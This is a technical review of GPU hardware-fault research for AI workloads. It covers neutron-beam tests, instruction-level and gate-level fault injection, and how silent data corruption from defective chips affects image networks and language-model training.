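Suppose a GPU makes 100 errors in 24 hours in a beam of 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, the intensity reported in the paper. About 3 × 10^11 neutrons will have passed through each square centimetre. The formula gives 4.3 × 10^(−9) errors an hour, or one error in about 27,000 years. A cluster of 10,000 such GPUs would have one every 2.7 years.

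The paper gives inconsistent figures for its beam's intensity. The introduction gives about 8 times the natural level, which must be a slip, and the methods section gives about eight orders of magnitude above it. The intensities the paper reports give a factor of about 970 million, or nearly nine orders of magnitude. At that intensity, one 24-hour test equals about 2.7 million years of natural exposure, so the paper's total of "more than 380,000 years" also looks far too low. These slips matter for absolute error rates, but not for the share of errors that are serious, which the paper uses to compare the beam with NVBitFI.

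The main drawback of a beam is that experimenters see a wrong output or a crash, but not which circuit the neutron hit. A beam can also cause damage that would not occur in normal use. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reports that a high-intensity beam damaged cells in a GPU's memory and caused intermittent errors.

### Predicting error rates for 15 programs

Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, tested whether fault injection can predict the error rates that a beam measures. They ran 15 programs, including object-detection networks, on two generations of NVIDIA GPU, Kepler and Volta. With error correction on, so that memory errors could be ignored, their prediction was

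predicted rate = φ × Σ (fᵢ × Aᵢ × Rᵢ)

For each type of instruction i, fᵢ is how much the program uses it, Aᵢ is the chance that a corrupted result spoils the output, and Rᵢ is how often neutrons corrupt that instruction. The factor φ accounts for how much of the GPU the program keeps busy. The researchers got Aᵢ from fault injection, but they measured Rᵢ in the beam with small test programs that each repeated a single instruction, so even this prediction depended partly on beam data.

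For silent errors, most predictions were within a factor of five of the measured rate, which is reasonable for such a simple model. On the Volta GPU with error correction on, however, predicted and measured rates differed by about tenfold on average. The neural networks were not especially easy to predict either. On the Kepler GPU without error correction, the prediction was 12 times too low for YOLOv2, an object-detection network, and 7 times too high for its successor, YOLOv3.

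The predictions for crashes were much worse. On average, the measured crash rate was 60 to 46,700 times the predicted one, depending on the GPU and whether error correction was on. The researchers conclude that most crashes start in parts of the GPU that the injectors can't reach. A separate beam study by Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues found that illegal memory accesses and interface errors were among the more likely sources of crashes. NVBitFI can cause an illegal memory access by corrupting an address, but it can't disturb the hardware that connects the GPU to the rest of the computer.

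### YOLOv3 with four kinds of fault

In their 2022 study, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues examined how serious the silent errors were. They called an error critical if the network missed an object, reported one that wasn't there or put an image in the wrong class, and tolerable if the output changed without affecting the result. They tested a Kepler K40 running YOLOv1, Faster R-CNN and ResNet in the beam, along with a Volta V100 running YOLOv3. They also used NVBitFI to inject more than 35,000 faults into YOLOv3 and matrix multiplication, which accounts for 70% to 86% of the networks' operations.

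The matrix multiplications gave the clearest evidence against single bit flips as a model of neutron-induced errors. In the beam, one neutron usually corrupted several numbers in the result, often in a rectangular block, whereas a single bit flip injected with NVBitFI always corrupted exactly one number. When the GPU multiplied the matrices with ordinary instructions, at least 95% of the warp-wide injections produced rectangular blocks.

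For YOLOv3, the researchers injected 2,000 faults of each kind at each precision. The rounded figures below come from ratios in the paper.

| Source of the faults | Critical errors, 16-bit numbers | Critical errors, 32-bit numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single bit flip | about 7% | about 3% |
| Random value in one thread | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Random values in a whole warp | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| All four kinds of fault together | about 24% | about 27% |
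| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |

With the fourth kind of fault, zeros in a whole warp, only 13.7% of 16-bit injections and 4.0% of 32-bit ones changed the output at all.

When all four kinds of fault were injected, the results came close to those from the beam. With 32-bit numbers, the injections caused 8.66 times as many critical errors as single bit flips alone. With 16-bit numbers, they caused 3.53 times as many, a figure the paper's abstract leaves out. A developer who tested YOLOv3 only with single bit flips would have badly underestimated how often a silent error makes it miss an object or detect one that isn't there.

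Most of this gap seems to come from the size of the wrong numbers, not from how many threads are wrong. With 32-bit numbers, a random value in one thread was about 13 times as harmful as a bit flip. Zeros in 32 threads did little damage. This fits how floating-point numbers are stored. About 42% of random 32-bit patterns represent numbers above a million or below minus a million. A single flip hits the top exponent bit only one time in 32 (3.1%), close to the 2.9% of single flips that changed the network's output.

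### How much the match proves

The close match with the beam is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the mix of faults. The study weighted the four kinds equally but doesn't show that neutrons cause them equally often. Single flips alone gave about 3% with 32-bit numbers, and warp-wide random values gave about 50%, so some mixture of the two would match almost any beam result in between. The study provides good evidence that single flips are too mild, but it doesn't establish the right mix.

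The choice of images may also have raised all the injection figures. Testing every image from the beam experiments would have taken too long, so the researchers injected faults only while YOLOv3 processed images that had already led to critical errors in the beam. Those images may be unusually easy to get wrong. The comparison between kinds of fault is more reliable, because every kind used the same selection of images.

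The percentages may also not measure the same thing. The beam figures are shares of silent errors, since nobody can count the neutrons that hit the chip without effect. The paper doesn't clearly state whether the injection figures are also shares of silent errors or of all injected faults. If they are shares of all faults, the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

The match covers one network on one GPU, because the K40 was tested only in the beam. Some of the K40 results are also hard to explain. Turning on error correction reduced YOLOv1's silent errors by 21%, but the critical share of them rose from 8% to 61%, so critical errors became about six times as frequent. The researchers explain this by saying that error correction removes the simple errors and leaves the complex ones. That would raise the critical share, but not the number of critical errors.

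Both GPUs are old, and results from one generation may not hold for the next. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* found that the registers of the Kepler GPU had about ten times the error rate of those in the Volta GPU, which was made with a newer manufacturing process. NVIDIA has continued to test newer processes at ChipIR. *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024) explains that the results help the company decide how much error-correction circuitry a design needs. These tests measure how often errors occur, but checking whether NVBitFI's faults match real ones on a newer chip would also require running the same AI model in the beam and under injection.

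### Language models on a newer GPU

In a January 2026 study, Chai and colleagues extended instruction-level injection to language models, using NVIDIA's A100, the generation after the V100. They tested six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. They modified NVBitFI to allow several faults in one run and to flip bits in the registers an instruction reads instead of the one it writes.

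With one fault, 21.7% of runs either crashed or produced a different text, and with eight faults, 85.6% did. The faults don't appear to make one another worse, though Chai and colleagues describe the increase as severe degradation as errors accumulate. If each fault independently has a 21.7% chance of causing a crash or a different text, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − (1 − 0.217)^8, or 85.9%, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

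Crashes and silent errors depended on different bits. Flips in the lowest bits of a register caused silent errors in less than 1% of runs but crashes in about 17%. Many registers hold memory addresses or counters, and even a small change to one can send the GPU to the wrong location. Silent errors were most common after flips in the top exponent bit, reaching about 24% in the GPT-2 and Llama models. Faults in integer instructions, which calculate addresses, mainly caused crashes, while faults in floating-point instructions caused 59% of the silent errors.

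The most vulnerable part of the models was the final layer, which turns internal numbers into scores for each possible next token. In the smaller Qwen model, more than 18% of the errors that reached this layer's output also changed the text. The layers that rescale numbers to a standard range were the most robust, and generally less than 2% of the errors that reached their output changed the text.

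The study's findings on tasks are less reliable. Chai and colleagues conclude that models withstand faults better when reasoning than when summarizing or predicting text. But they used only single questions or passages from each dataset, so the differences may reflect those examples. The effect of model size is also uncertain, because the larger model in each family had fewer abnormal runs overall but was less reliable in most task-by-task comparisons.

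The silent-error figures also count any change in the text, even if the answer is still right, so they are not comparable with the critical errors in YOLOv3. More importantly, the study injected only bit flips in single threads, with no warp-wide faults, and included no beam test. The earlier beam results suggest that real crashes would be more common than the injections imply, and that real silent errors might do more damage. But those results come from older chips and different kinds of network, so they don't justify multiplying the language-model figures by 8.66.

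### Faults that last for the whole run

Beam tests are also of little use for permanent faults. Guerrero Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and Sonza Reorda (2025), in *Effective Fault Effects Evaluation for Permanent Faults in GPUs executing DNNs*, extended NVBitFI to imitate these while a network is making predictions. (Other researchers have injected instruction-level faults during training.)

The tool simulates a register bit stuck at 1 by inserting code after every instruction that writes to that register. The code sets the bit back to 1, but only for threads that would use the broken register. To simulate a broken arithmetic unit, the tool forces a bit in the inputs or outputs of one type of instruction whenever that unit executes it.

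Across more than 160,000 permanent faults injected into ten image-recognition networks, the crash rate depended heavily on which part of the GPU was faulty. Among faults in a thread's registers, 32% to 55% crashed the program, depending on the network. More than 40% of faults in the integer units caused a crash, but none did in the main floating-point units or the tensor cores, which specialize in matrix multiplication. The floating-point units and tensor cores only do the network's arithmetic, while the integer units also compute memory addresses.

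The first ten or so registers were the most sensitive. They hold the numbers that determine which data each thread processes, so a stuck bit can make a thread process the wrong data every time. In runs that finished, faults in one of these registers cut accuracy by up to 90% on average.

Guerrero Balaguera and colleagues also tested about three million stuck bits in the networks' weights and found that the instruction-level faults could do more harm. But the two tests damage different amounts of the computation, since a stuck bit in memory corrupts one weight, while a broken register can corrupt every calculation that passes through it.

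The harm also depends on how much of the GPU is broken. The researchers placed the faults in the GPU's busiest multiprocessor, a block of circuits that runs many threads, so faults elsewhere might do slightly less harm. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier test of a small digit-recognition network, in which register faults caused crashes in 64% of cases on a GPU with 38 multiprocessors and 75% on a GPU with only one.

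No beam result supports the assumption that one bit at the edge of a unit stays stuck. A defect deep inside a multiplier could corrupt only some of its results and affect different bits each time.

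## Simulating defects in the logic gates of a GPU

Gate-level injection uses a simulator to place a defect in the chip's circuits, such as in a multiplier, and work out which results go wrong. So unlike users of hooks or NVBitFI, the researcher doesn't have to guess what the errors look like. In a large study of a data-centre GPU, the errors looked quite different from the single random bit flips that many injectors use. But the simulated defects were always present, while many real ones cause errors only occasionally.

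### From a broken wire to corrupted memory

Chip designers describe a circuit as registers and the operations between them. Software turns this description into a netlist, which lists every logic gate and the wires between them. A gate-level simulator calculates each gate's output as the chip runs. To inject a stuck-at fault, the researcher holds one point in the netlist at 0 or 1 for the whole run.

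Suppose a circuit adds two 4-bit numbers column by column from the right, as people do on paper, and the wire that carries a 1 from the first column to the second is stuck at 0.

| Sum | Correct result | Result with the broken wire | Wrong bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 + 1 | 0011 (3) | 0011 (3) | 0 |
| 3 + 1 | 0100 (4) | 0010 (2) | 2 |
| 7 + 1 | 1000 (8) | 0110 (6) | 3 |

The same broken wire can leave one sum correct and cause three wrong bits in another, so a tool that always flips one bit cannot reproduce the wire's effects.

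Tung and colleagues, a team from Duke University, NVIDIA and the University of Rochester, used this method for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. Each of their experiments went as follows:

1. Fix one point in the GPU's netlist at 0 or 1.
2. Run a small program on the simulated GPU.
3. Record any DUE, or a hang if the program takes more than twice as long as the golden run.
4. Otherwise, compare the memory that holds the program's output with the golden run. If they differ, record silent data corruption and list the location and wrong bits of every wrong value.

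### Too slow for whole AI models

Even simulators that work with registers rather than individual gates are extremely slow. *GSIM* (2025) reports that they typically run large designs at a few thousand clock cycles per second, while a real GPU runs at more than a billion. *FoldSim* (Wang, Rout and colleagues, 2026) reports that multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes 26 hours on a simulated GPU with four multiprocessors. That multiplication takes about 2 billion arithmetic operations. A language model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion to produce one token, so at the same rate each token would take about a week. An injection study would have to repeat the run thousands of times.

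FoldSim cut the 26 hours to 4.24 seconds by running the design on a reconfigurable chip. But it reproduces the GPU's registers and data paths, not its individual gates.

Some researchers simulate gates only in the part of the chip that contains the fault. *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a full gate-level study of LeNet, a very small image classifier, would take more than 10,000 days. The study instead simulated the gates of the units that fetch, decode and schedule instructions, and tested single instructions. It sorted the effects of about 583,000 faults into 13 kinds of instruction error, then injected those errors into whole programs on real GPUs. For ordinary processors, *From Gates to SDCs* (Chatzopoulos, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) put gate-level adders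 and multipliers inside a faster simulator of the rest of the chip. This slowed the simulator by less than 4%, so it could run 17 programs to the end.

Tung and colleagues simulated every gate in their GPU model, but they reduced the model to two multiprocessors and ran only tiny programs. Their experiments still took more than three million simulator hours, or about 340 years on one simulator.

### What the corrupted memory contained

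The study used 63 programs. Each performed one operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, in one number format, on either the ordinary arithmetic units or the tensor cores. The researchers sampled fault locations evenly across the logic of the multiprocessors and discarded those that a program could not reveal. For one typical program, this left 1,507 of 6,925 locations.

The simulations produced about 25,000 cases of silent data corruption and 28,000 DUEs or hangs. The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values.

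| What the correct value became | Share of wrong values |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another valid but wrong number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or "not a number" (NaN) | 1.01% |

The table gives shares of wrong values, not of faults. The average silent case contained about 24,000 wrong values, so a fault that corrupts an entire large output counts far more than one that corrupts a few values. The table therefore doesn't mean that half of all defects produce zeros.

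Tung and colleagues infer from the last row that checks for NaN and infinity may catch only a small subset of silent corruptions. This inference is shaky, because a single NaN among thousands of wrong values is enough to trigger such a check. The share of cases with at least one NaN or infinity would be more informative, and it could be well above 1%. However, evidence from GPUs in real use suggests that most cases do escape these checks. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026) ran a more thorough detector during 35 million GPU-hours of language-model training at ByteDance. It found 18 incidents of silent corruption, only three of which had caused a visible training failure, such as a NaN.

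The damage also depended on which part of the GPU was broken.

| Location of the fault | Typical damage |
| --- | --- |
| Control logic, which schedules work | Often 20% to 75% of a multiprocessor's output, mostly turned to zero |
| First-level cache and data buffers | Many wrong values, mostly valid numbers |
| Arithmetic units and tensor cores | Fewer wrong values per fault, with NaN and infinity more common in tensor cores |

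Control faults are often detected, but those that aren't can disrupt many tasks at once. Arithmetic units take up most of the chip's area, so they contain most of the possible faults, though each fault does less harm.

### Testing the assumptions of simpler injectors

Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the corruptions in the "valid but wrong" group. That group is 48% of all wrong values, so single flips account for at most about 19% of the total. This is strong evidence against using one flip, or NVBitFI's two neighbouring flips, to imitate a permanent defect in a GPU's logic. It says less about transient faults, which Dunlavy and colleagues imitate with single flips, because a particle can change one stored bit without breaking any gates. (The neutron-beam results are the better evidence there.)

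Tung and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Alibaba's processors, in which 72% to 98% of bit-flip errors changed only one bit. They present this as a difference between CPUs and GPUs. However, the Alibaba figures come from real defective chips and the GPU figures from simulated stuck-at faults, so some of the difference may be due to the method.

Many injectors also treat every bit as equally likely to flip. In the gate-level results, higher bits were less likely to flip than lower ones, and exponent bits flipped least. Tung and colleagues think this is because the exponent circuits are simpler than the mantissa circuits. An injector that chooses bits evenly will therefore flip the top exponent bit, the most harmful one, too often.

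Injecting more flips can make this problem worse. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) flips four randomly chosen bits in each number it corrupts. In a 16-bit number, four flips hit the top exponent bit one time in four, compared with one in sixteen for a single flip. The tool imitates transient faults. Using its method for permanent defects would make the amount of harm less realistic, even though the number of flips would be more realistic.

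The bias towards low bits may not hold for other chips. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) simulated stuck-at faults in a design resembling Google's TPU, a chip built for neural networks, and found that the faults often affected the higher bits of a result. Simulating one design with errors measured on another may therefore be inaccurate.

The third assumption is that errors occur in unrelated locations. To test it, Tung and colleagues numbered the output values and grouped them by the remainder after division by 32, the number of threads in a warp. Randomly scattered errors would give all 32 groups similar error rates, but the rates repeated every 16 groups for faults in the tensor cores and every 4 for 32-bit floating-point results from the ordinary arithmetic units. This is likely because a GPU sends the work of many threads through shared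 circuits, so one defect affects values at regular intervals.

Lei and colleagues saw similar regularity on a real faulty GPU. In an output of 768 × 2,048 numbers, errors recurred at regular intervals along both rows and columns, mostly in runs of four. They traced the errors to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit.

Errors in a regular pattern can defeat a protection that works well against scattered ones. For example, a check that can repair one wrong number per row would pass most tests in which the injector corrupts a few random numbers. It would fail if every sixteenth number in a row of 2,048 were wrong, because the row would then contain 128 errors.

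### Drawing faults from the measured distributions

Gate-level simulation is too slow for AI models, but its results can guide a fast software injector. Tung and colleagues propose a template for this:

1. Choose an operation, a number format and a broken part of the GPU, and look up the errors that the simulations recorded for that combination.
2. Lay out the operation's output as a single line of numbers, and cut it into chunks that match the repeating pattern.
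3. For each place in a chunk, use the measured rates to decide whether the number stays correct or becomes zero, NaN, infinity or another wrong number.
4. If it becomes another wrong number, draw the number of flipped bits and their positions from the measured distributions.

In an invented example, an output has eight 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the error pattern repeats every four numbers. The second number in each chunk of four is always wrong, with a 30% chance of becoming zero and a 70% chance of bit flips. The other numbers are always correct.

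| Position | Place in chunk | Correct value | Random draw | Injected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | No error | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | Zero | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | No error | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | No error | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | No error | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | Three flipped mantissa bits | 1.3125 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.25 | No error | 0.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | No error | 1 |

The model then continues running with the injected values. A single random bit flip would have changed only one of the eight numbers, possibly turning 0.5 into 32,768.

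The template loses some of the structure that the simulations found. Suppose half the defects in a unit always corrupt the second place in each chunk and the other half always corrupt the third. With error rates averaged over the unit, the template would corrupt each place half the time, which matches neither kind of defect. The user can avoid this by taking the error rates from one simulated fault instead of a whole unit. The template also draws each error separately, so it may scatter zeros across a region that a real control fault would set entirely to zero.

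Tung and colleagues did not test the template on an AI model, so there is no direct evidence that it predicts a model's failures better than simple flips do. Some of the same researchers did use a similar approach on language models in *LLM-PRISM*, which replayed error patterns from register-transfer-level simulations during training.

### How closely stuck-at faults resemble real defects

Real defects also include short circuits between wires and connections that have become too slow. Tung and colleagues left these out because commercial simulators generally don't support them. They argue that this matters little because the error pattern depends mainly on how the gates are connected, so most local defects send errors along the same paths to the same outputs, whatever their cause. They expect that defects affecting a larger area could spread errors more widely, but in a broadly similar pattern.

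This argument is reasonable about where errors occur, and the regular pattern on ByteDance's faulty GPU supports it. It is weaker about which bits go wrong. *CREATE* (2026) analysed signal timing in an 8-bit multiplication circuit and found frequent timing errors in the higher bits, because signals usually take longer to reach them. A slow connection could therefore produce nearly the opposite bias from the one Tung and colleagues measured, although *CREATE* studied whole-number arithmetic at reduced voltage rather than a single defect.

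The argument also does not cover how often a defect causes an error. A stuck-at fault gives the same wrong answer whenever the same inputs reach it, but when Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU, errors occurred at an estimated rate of two in a billion. The wrong answers also varied. One was close to zero, one was a large number with the wrong sign, and one was infinity. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the work that had exposed the fault in each of 23 defective GPUs. Some GPUs failed every time, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million runs.

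Factory testing may explain part of this mismatch. Manufacturers test chips for stuck-at faults, so a chip with an obvious one is unlikely to reach a data centre. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, describe the defects that Google finds after these tests, and call stuck-at faults "grossly inaccurate" as a model of real defects. In Google's checks of AI chips already known to be defective, the median rate was about one wrong output per 1,090 hours of checked work, whereas many of the simulated control faults would have ruined much of the output in the first run.

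Stuck-at faults probably resemble the late stage of wear in a chip better than the early stage, when errors are rare and hard to trace. Only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues studied appeared in testing before the GPUs entered service, and error rates typically rose once a fault had appeared. The manufacturer's analysis pointed to gradual changes in electrical resistance.

The large share of zeros may partly reflect how the simulation was set up. The output memory started out full of zeros, so if a control fault stopped a calculation, the zeros stayed there. AI software often reuses memory without clearing it, and the same fault would then leave old numbers from an earlier calculation. The study doesn't separate zeros that the GPU wrote from zeros that it failed to overwrite, which it could have done by filling the memory with a recognizable pattern before each run. Until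 someone does that, an injector based on these figures should probably leave old data in memory for some of the faults recorded as producing zeros.

The reduced GPU also inflates the share of a program's output that one fault can ruin. With two multiprocessors, that share can be half, but on a GPU with 100, a single broken multiprocessor would handle only about 1% of the work. The findings about damage within a multiprocessor may still apply to a full-sized GPU.

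Small programs with artificial inputs cover only part of what an AI model does. The first detected error was in a plain matrix multiplication for only four of the 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined. For the rest, it was in operations such as attention and normalization, some of which also contain matrix multiplications. Inputs also matter. In experiments by Chatzopoulos and colleagues, the share of faults in a multiplier that ever produced a wrong result ranged from 65% to 98%, depending on the program.

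Outside researchers can't easily check the results, because Tung and colleagues don't name the GPU and manufacturers keep netlists secret. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues used an open-source GPU model, but it runs a much older instruction set and may not fail the same way as current hardware.

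## Replaying chip defects during language-model training

Training a language model takes thousands of steps, so one defective GPU can corrupt the same model repeatedly. *LLM-PRISM*, a study by Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, simulated defects in NVIDIA's H100 GPU and replayed the resulting errors while small language models trained. Most runs produced a normal model, but some crashed and a few produced a much worse one. Experiments on real defective machines also found that training usually survives, and suggest that the replayed faults were harsher than many real ones.

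### Why a recurring defect does more harm than a single flip

A training step begins with the forward pass. The model processes a batch of text, and the software computes a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted each next token. The backward pass then works back through the layers to calculate gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the loss. A program called the optimizer then updates the weights. When many GPUs share the work, each typically processes different text, and they average their gradients before the update.

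If a GPU flips one bit in one gradient, the update is slightly wrong, but the next step calculates fresh gradients and can undo much of the damage. A defect that corrupts one step in 100 causes 100 wrong updates in a 10,000-step run. If it corrupts every step, the model has no clean steps in which to recover.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao measured this effect in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. They trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps on one GPU while flipping an exponent bit in a matrix multiplication that training was especially sensitive to.

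| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

In a separate test, a fault that lasted one step had no measurable effect on the final loss, while one that lasted nine steps in a row raised it to 4.35.

### Over 6,000 error signatures from the H100

Tyagi and colleagues recorded calculations from real training and replayed them on simulated parts of the H100, including its arithmetic units, tensor cores, registers and caches. Simulating a whole training run at register-transfer level would have taken far too long. The researchers injected one stuck-at fault at a time, and placed more faults in the parts that take up more of the chip. The simulation used NVIDIA's own design for the H100 (several of them work there), and the training experiments ran on H100s.

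This produced over 6,000 error signatures. Each signature records which bits changed, how far the results were from the correct values, and how the wrong values were arranged. For example, a stuck bit in a tensor core corrupted 3 × 3 patches of a matrix, always flipping the same bit. A stuck output bit in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but made a few very far from correct. A stuck bit in a cache corrupted an entire row.

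The simulated design includes the H100's error protection, so the researchers could discard faults that the hardware masked, corrected or detected, and replay only the silent ones. This suits a study of silent corruption, but it means their crash rates leave out every run that a hardware alarm would have stopped.

### Placing a fault in the training run

The replay tool works inside Megatron-LM, a widely used program for training language models. It describes each fault with seven parameters.

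| Parameter | What it determines | During a run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | Which GPU is faulty | Fixed |
| Fault checkpoint | The step at which the defect appears | Fixed |
| Error rate, r | The chance that the defect corrupts a given step | Fixed |
| Layer | Which layer of the model the error hits | Redrawn |
| Training phase | Whether the error hits the layer's output, the gradients for its inputs or the gradients for its weights | Redrawn |
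| Fault density | How many numbers in the affected block are wrong | Redrawn |
| Bit-flip profile | Which bits flip, and how many | Redrawn |

The tool keeps the faulty GPU, the starting step and the error rate fixed because they are properties of the defect. The other settings depend on which calculation the broken circuit is doing, so the tool picks them at random again each time the defect activates. It is equally likely to pick any of the three training phases. Two of the three belong to the backward pass, which also does two matrix multiplications per layer for every one in the forward pass.

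At each step, the tool activates the defect with probability r, so a defect with r = 0.001 activates once in 1,000 steps on average. A permanent defect can have a low r because a broken path causes errors only when data pass through it, and some defects cause errors only at certain temperatures or voltages.

The following invented example has 16 GPUs training a 12-layer model. GPU 5 develops a defect with r = 0.5 at step 2,571.

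| Step | What GPU 5 corrupts | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,571 | Nothing | The update is correct |
| 2,572 | A 3 × 3 patch in the output of layer 7 | Layers 8 to 12 use the wrong numbers, so GPU 5 calculates slightly wrong gradients |
| 2,573 | Nothing | Training continues from slightly wrong weights |
| 2,574 | A row of the weight gradients in layer 2 | Averaging with 15 correct GPUs shrinks the error to a sixteenth |
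| 2,575 | The output of layer 10, where one number becomes enormous | The loss becomes NaN, and the software skips the update |

Skipping the update is a standard safeguard. Training software often multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't get rounded to zero. When the loss becomes NaN, the software discards the step and halves the factor. An occasional NaN therefore wastes little more than one step. If NaNs keep occurring, the factor becomes very small, the software skips many updates, and the model stops learning.

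### What happened in 7,664 training runs

Tyagi and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch, with 4,681 runs of GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and 2,983 of GPT-2 Medium (355 million). They used FP16, BF16 and FP8 (an 8-bit floating-point format). Each run used 16 H100s, one of which was faulty.

They judged the finished models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The fault-free perplexity was 28.54, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 or 29 equally likely tokens. Repeated fault-free runs differed by up to 1%, so the researchers counted a model as changed only if its perplexity moved by more than that. They counted a run as a crash if it produced no valid perplexity.

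Between 57% and 76% of runs ended unchanged, depending on the format and model size. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Small, where the unchanged share is 100% minus the shares of the other outcomes.

| Format | Crashed | Finished with changed perplexity | Unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% | 72.3% |
| BF16 | 26.9% | 6.3% | 66.8% |
| FP8 | 41.9% | 0.5% | 57.6% |

The researchers sorted the ways the loss behaved into four patterns:

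- Spike and recover. The loss occasionally jumps or becomes NaN, then returns to normal.
- Spike and degrade. NaNs come so often that the safeguard fails and the loss keeps rising.
- Silent degradation. The loss never becomes NaN but settles above its normal level.
- Gradual drift. The loss looks normal while the weights move steadily away from those of the fault-free run.

With FP8, silent degradation and gradual drift never occurred, so a run either recovered or failed outright.

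The paper ranks FP8 as the most resilient format and FP16 as the least, based on the spread of final perplexities. Ranking by crash rate gives the reverse order. A crashed run has no final perplexity, so FP8 looks good partly because its worst runs are left out of the comparison. FP8 is better if the main concern is a bad model going unnoticed, since a crash is obvious, but FP16 runs finished most often.

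Tyagi and colleagues attribute the higher crash rates of BF16 and FP8 to their narrower range of values. This can't be right for BF16, which has a much wider range than FP16. A more likely reason is that flipping the top exponent bit can increase a BF16 number far more than an FP16 number, so later calculations are more likely to overflow.

### The severe cases behind a normal median

With FP16 and a defect active at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost exactly the fault-free value. But the 95th percentile was 192.4, nearly seven times the median, so at least one in 20 finished runs produced a very poor model. A company that trains only one large model could get one of these runs, so it can't rely on the median.

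At error rates from 0.001 to 0.01, perplexity was statistically indistinguishable from the fault-free value. Damage appeared only at rates of 0.05 and above. Defects that began at step 2,571 did more harm than those that began at step 5,142 or 7,713.

The overall percentages pool runs at all these rates, so they partly depend on how many runs the researchers did at each rate. They don't estimate the odds of each outcome with a real defective GPU. Tyagi and colleagues expect most real defects to activate rarely, in which case a larger share of real runs would end unchanged.

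However, models with normal perplexity could still do worse on language tasks. GPT-2 Medium models from the "spike and recover" and "gradual drift" groups scored below fault-free ones when filling in missing words in children's books and resolving ambiguous pronouns.

### Training on 15 machines with real defects

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, February 2025) reported how real defects affect training. A cloud provider gave the researchers access to 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent data corruption. Some had been healthy at first and failed only after customers had used them for training. The researchers paired each machine with a healthy one and ran the same training on both. Their software fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defect.

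They first compared the outputs of individual parts of a language model similar in design to Llama 3 8B. After each comparison, they overwrote the faulty machine's results with the correct ones to stop errors from accumulating. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. The table shows results for five of them in the forward pass of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones.

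| Machine | Share of values that were wrong | Largest average error, as a multiple of the correct value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 2.9% | 318 |
| 10 | 0.48% | 1,120 |
| 1 | 0.0016% | 99 |
| 7 | 0.0002% | 43 |
| 14 | 0.0000000065% | 1.1 |

The errors came in bursts. Machine 7 made none for most of the training, while machines 10 and 11 made the most in the first few steps, probably because starting the run put a heavy load on the system.

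These frequencies are probably too low, because the constant checking left the chips less busy. Machine 14 rarely made errors under these checks, but it was wrong at every step when the researchers compared only the gradients, once per step. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect at ByteDance when detailed monitoring lowered the error rates of two defective GPUs. Injection doesn't have this problem, since the experimenter knows exactly which errors occurred.

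Large errors in individual values had little effect on the gradients as a whole. In the worst case, on machine 11, the error in the gradients was 5.1% of their total size (the square root of the sum of their squares).

Ma and colleagues then let errors accumulate. When they trained a model from scratch, the loss on all 15 faulty machines was nearly identical to the loss on healthy ones, though the weights drifted apart. They also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most results were normal, but on machine 6 the loss spiked near the end of one task, and accuracy was 0% instead of 90.8%. On other machines, the loss spiked earlier and training recovered.

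### Where simulated and real defects agree

Both studies found that training usually tolerates a defective chip and that the loss can look normal while the weights change, but different weights aren't necessarily worse. On the real machines, the weights drifted at similar speeds even though the errors differed enormously in size and frequency. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only shifts training slightly onto another path, and that further training then widens the difference. Reordering the training data has a similar effect. On one set of maths questions, it changed 57% of the model's answers, while a defective machine typically changed 35% to 42%. LLM-PRISM's "gradual drift" is therefore weak evidence of damage unless the model also scores worse than fault-free models trained with different random seeds.

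Early training is also vulnerable on real defective machines. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained models on 12 such machines. With an aggressive learning rate, models trained on five of the machines ended with a clearly higher loss than one trained on a healthy machine, and training on one of the five failed to converge. When training started from a healthy model that had already passed the unstable early phase, the defective machines raised the final loss by at most 0.05% under the same settings.

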